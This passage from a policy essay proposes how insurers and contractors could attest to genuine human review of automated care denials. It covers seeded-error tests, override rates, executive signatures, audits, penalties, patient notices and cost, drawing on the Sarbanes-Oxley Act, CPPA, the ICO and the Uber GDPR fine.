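In the seeded-error test, the physicians caught 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. With only 60 errors, their true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range as

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate of 0.75, *n* is 60, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 63% to 84%.

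If a regulator required reviewers to catch at least 70% of errors, catching 45 out of 60 would not show that they met the requirement. They would need to catch 49 for the bottom of the range to reach 70%. Testing with 240 errors at the same catch rate would narrow the range to about 69% to 80%, so running the test continuously and combining the results is better than relying on one small test a year.

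The physicians caught 75% of the tool's errors, but they also overturned 6 of the 60 correct predictions, or 10%. Suppose the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 real cases. At these rates, the physicians would correct 75 of the errors and miss 25, but would also overturn 90 of the 900 correct predictions. Total errors would rise from 100 to 115. A regulator might still prefer this result, because 75 patients would keep care they needed while the plan paid for 90 stays longer than it had to. If the attestation left out the 10% rate, the regulator would not see this trade-off.

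The results also help to reveal whether reviewers behave the same way outside the test. If they catch a share *c* of errors, overturn a share *f* of correct outputs, and the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the override rate should be about

*c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

With *c* at 75% and *f* at 10%, the override rate would be at least 10% however accurate the tool was. Even if sampling error had inflated *f* from a true value of 5%, the rate should be at least 5%. The contractor attests to 1%. Either the physicians recognised the test cases and took more care over them, or the test cases weren't typical of the real ones. Readers can discover this contradiction only if the contractor reports both the override rate and the test results, and an override rate is hard to interpret by itself anyway.

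*Builder, Defender, Breaker* asserts that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing its decisions. This is a good rule for an organisation but can be unfair to an individual. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a physician who has decided 20 cases with it has an 82% chance of having seen no errors to override.

As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, the test measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so the organisation should also describe the errors it planted.

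### Who signs

Reviewers should attest to what they did, and an executive should attest to the workload, the test results and the accuracy of the logs. Existing certification rules offer several models for the executive's attestation.

California's privacy regulations require a certification for cybersecurity audits. CPPA first proposed that a board member sign it, then changed the signer to an executive who is directly responsible for complying with the audit requirement and knows enough about the audit to give accurate information. The executive certifies under penalty of perjury that the information is true and that the business hasn't tried to influence the auditor's decisions. By April 2028, businesses must also attest that they have completed their required risk assessments, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). These certifications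 are for other risks, but the agency's reason for choosing a responsible executive also applies to human review, because a board member may not know how long physicians spend on each case.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their companies' financial reports. They must also certify that they have evaluated the internal controls behind the figures. The equivalent in an attestation of human review would be a statement that someone has tested whether the access logs record what reviewers open.

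A senior executive or authorised delegate of each Medicare Advantage plan must already certify, based on best knowledge, information and belief, the data that determine what the government pays the plan. CMS could extend this requirement to the care that plans refuse. It should drop the wording about belief or add a duty to investigate, because otherwise an executive could sign in good faith without ever asking how physicians work.

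The contractor's medical director should sign for its physicians, and a plan executive should also sign. Otherwise the plan could collect the contractor's certificates and disclaim responsibility if they turned out to be false. Under the ICO's audit checklist, *Human review*, an organisation that outsources its reviews should likewise check that the contractor does them at the right stage and as directed.

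### Who checks

An auditor can start by comparing a random sample of attestations with the logs. If 5% of attestations are false in a way the auditor could detect from the logs, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the chance falls to 63%.

Comparing forms with logs doesn't establish whether the reviews were any good. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes possible ways to test human oversight under the EU's AI Act, from simple checklists to studies that measure whether people detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. It notes that such studies require considerable expertise. An auditor of nursing decisions would need clinicians to do blind second reviews and someone who knows how to design a test.

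The regulator should choose the auditor or at least approve the choice, since a plan that pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. The auditor should also choose the planted errors and keep them secret. In its checklist, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, and tells organisations to log every override with the reviewer's reasons. An auditor should interview some reviewers without their managers present, because a rule against penalising disagreement may not be followed in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. In this case, the auditor could look for physicians who had tried to extend a stay and find out what happened.

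### Penalties for a false statement

The penalty should depend on what was false and whether the signer knew it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 10 years. For a wilful violation, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. Penalties that large might be reasonable for an executive who invented test results, but not for a physician who forgot to list a telephone call.

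Regulators can already impose large penalties for poor human review. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR's articles on automated decisions and on informing people, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator said Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

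The fine is large enough to worry any company, but it came more than three years after the conduct and wasn't for a false attestation. A patient who loses cover this week needs a faster remedy. Medicare's rule on defective notices could provide one if CMS treated a notice as invalid when the attestation behind it was false or missing. The plan would then owe the cost of care until two days after the patient received a valid notice. The patient would have to prove only that the attestation didn't match the logs, not that anyone lied. The independent reviewer would therefore need access to those logs during the appeal.

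### What the patient sees

The patient needs only the sentence or two in the notice about what the physician opened, not the whole form. The plan should generate that wording from the attestation so that the two can't differ. It should send the full form to the independent reviewer automatically and to the patient on request.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) takes a similar approach to solely automated decisions. It requires organisations to give people information about the specific decision made about them, not just repeat the privacy notice. It also recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. California dropped a proposed duty to notify people of adverse decisions, so someone there may have to request the information.

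The patient's copy can identify the physician by number if the regulator can match that number to a name. This protects physicians from harassment but still lets the regulator notice that one of them signed 400 denials in a day. The contractor's figures on workload, overrides and tests should be public because they are useful to journalists, doctors and people choosing a plan, though not to a patient with a day to appeal.

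### Whether the attestation would become another rubber stamp

A form that begins "I have reviewed all relevant information" and ends with a signature box would become a formality within weeks, because reviewers who approve decisions without reading the file will also sign the form without reading it. The version above is harder to complete this way because the logs supply most of the facts. But a language model could easily draft the reasons from the file, and a physician could sign them unread, so written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be. The recorded first view, the access log and the seeded-error test deserve more weight.

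Reviewers can try to defeat those as well. They can leave a document open without reading it, or enter a vague first view such as "approaching discharge" that fits any end date. Someone who knows that the system refers cases a few days before the predicted date can guess the prediction. The organisation can require a specific number of days in the first view and refer some cases at random times. It can't prevent every trick, but reviewers who routinely use tricks should do badly on the seeded errors unless they can recognise those cases. Comparing test results with the real override rate should catch some of the reviewers who can.

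Cost is a more serious objection for small organisations. Suppose software fills in most of the form, so that it takes a reviewer one extra minute. For the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, this would add about 68,000 hours, or a year's work for about 34 full-time staff. Reading each record for 20 minutes would take 20 times as long, so most of the expense is in the review itself, which insurers already say they carry out. An insurer that can't afford honest attestation probably hasn't been doing the reviews it describes. A small lender without access logs or a test programme has a stronger objection, but it could share an auditor and a set of test cases with others.

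Reviewers have reason to worry too, because organisations can blame them for a system's failures, as Detroit's police chief blamed investigators for a wrong facial recognition match. A signed form makes it easier for an insurer to blame a physician who had three minutes to review a case and no access to the patient's notes. To prevent this, the law should punish individual reviewers only for statements they knew were false. The form should also have a space for "I did not have enough time or information", and that answer should stop the denial until someone completes the review. An organisation that punishes reviewers for giving that answer should face the same penalty as for a false attestation.

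### Full and lighter versions

| Version | Suitable decisions | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Ending nursing care, stopping a benefit that pays for rent or food, dismissing a worker | Everything above for each case, plus the organisation's attestation |
| Light | Refusing a small loan, or a small claim for a completed treatment | Reviewer's role, records opened and time taken, all from logs, plus the organisation's attestation |
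| None for the individual case | Approvals; decisions the organisation openly describes as automated | Published error rates |

The full version makes sense when a wrong decision does serious harm before anyone can correct it and the result depends on a person's judgment. Losing nursing care on day 17 meets both conditions. A refused loan of a few hundred dollars usually doesn't, because the applicant can try another lender. An organisation could still require the full version for one light case in 20, chosen at random before the reviewer opens the file. This would give it some evidence about its ordinary reviews, with much less work than requiring the full version for every case.

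Openly automated decisions need no attestation of human review because nobody claims that a human reviewed them. Where the law permits full automation, an organisation can therefore legitimately avoid the paperwork by disclosing the automation. A bank that approves or refuses small loans in seconds could say that the decisions are automated, publish its error rate and let people ask for a person to look again. Under California's rules, businesses can offer a human appeal instead of letting people opt out of automation. The reviewer must consider relevant information the person sends and have the authority to change the decision, according to National Law Review. These appeals are human reviews, so they would need at least the light version of the attestation.

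The organisation should provide its own attestation even when each decision is small. Cigna's doctors allegedly used PxDx to deny claims in batches. A form for each denial might have cost more than some of the claims were worth, but a single check of the doctors' capacity would have shown that they could not have been reading the files.
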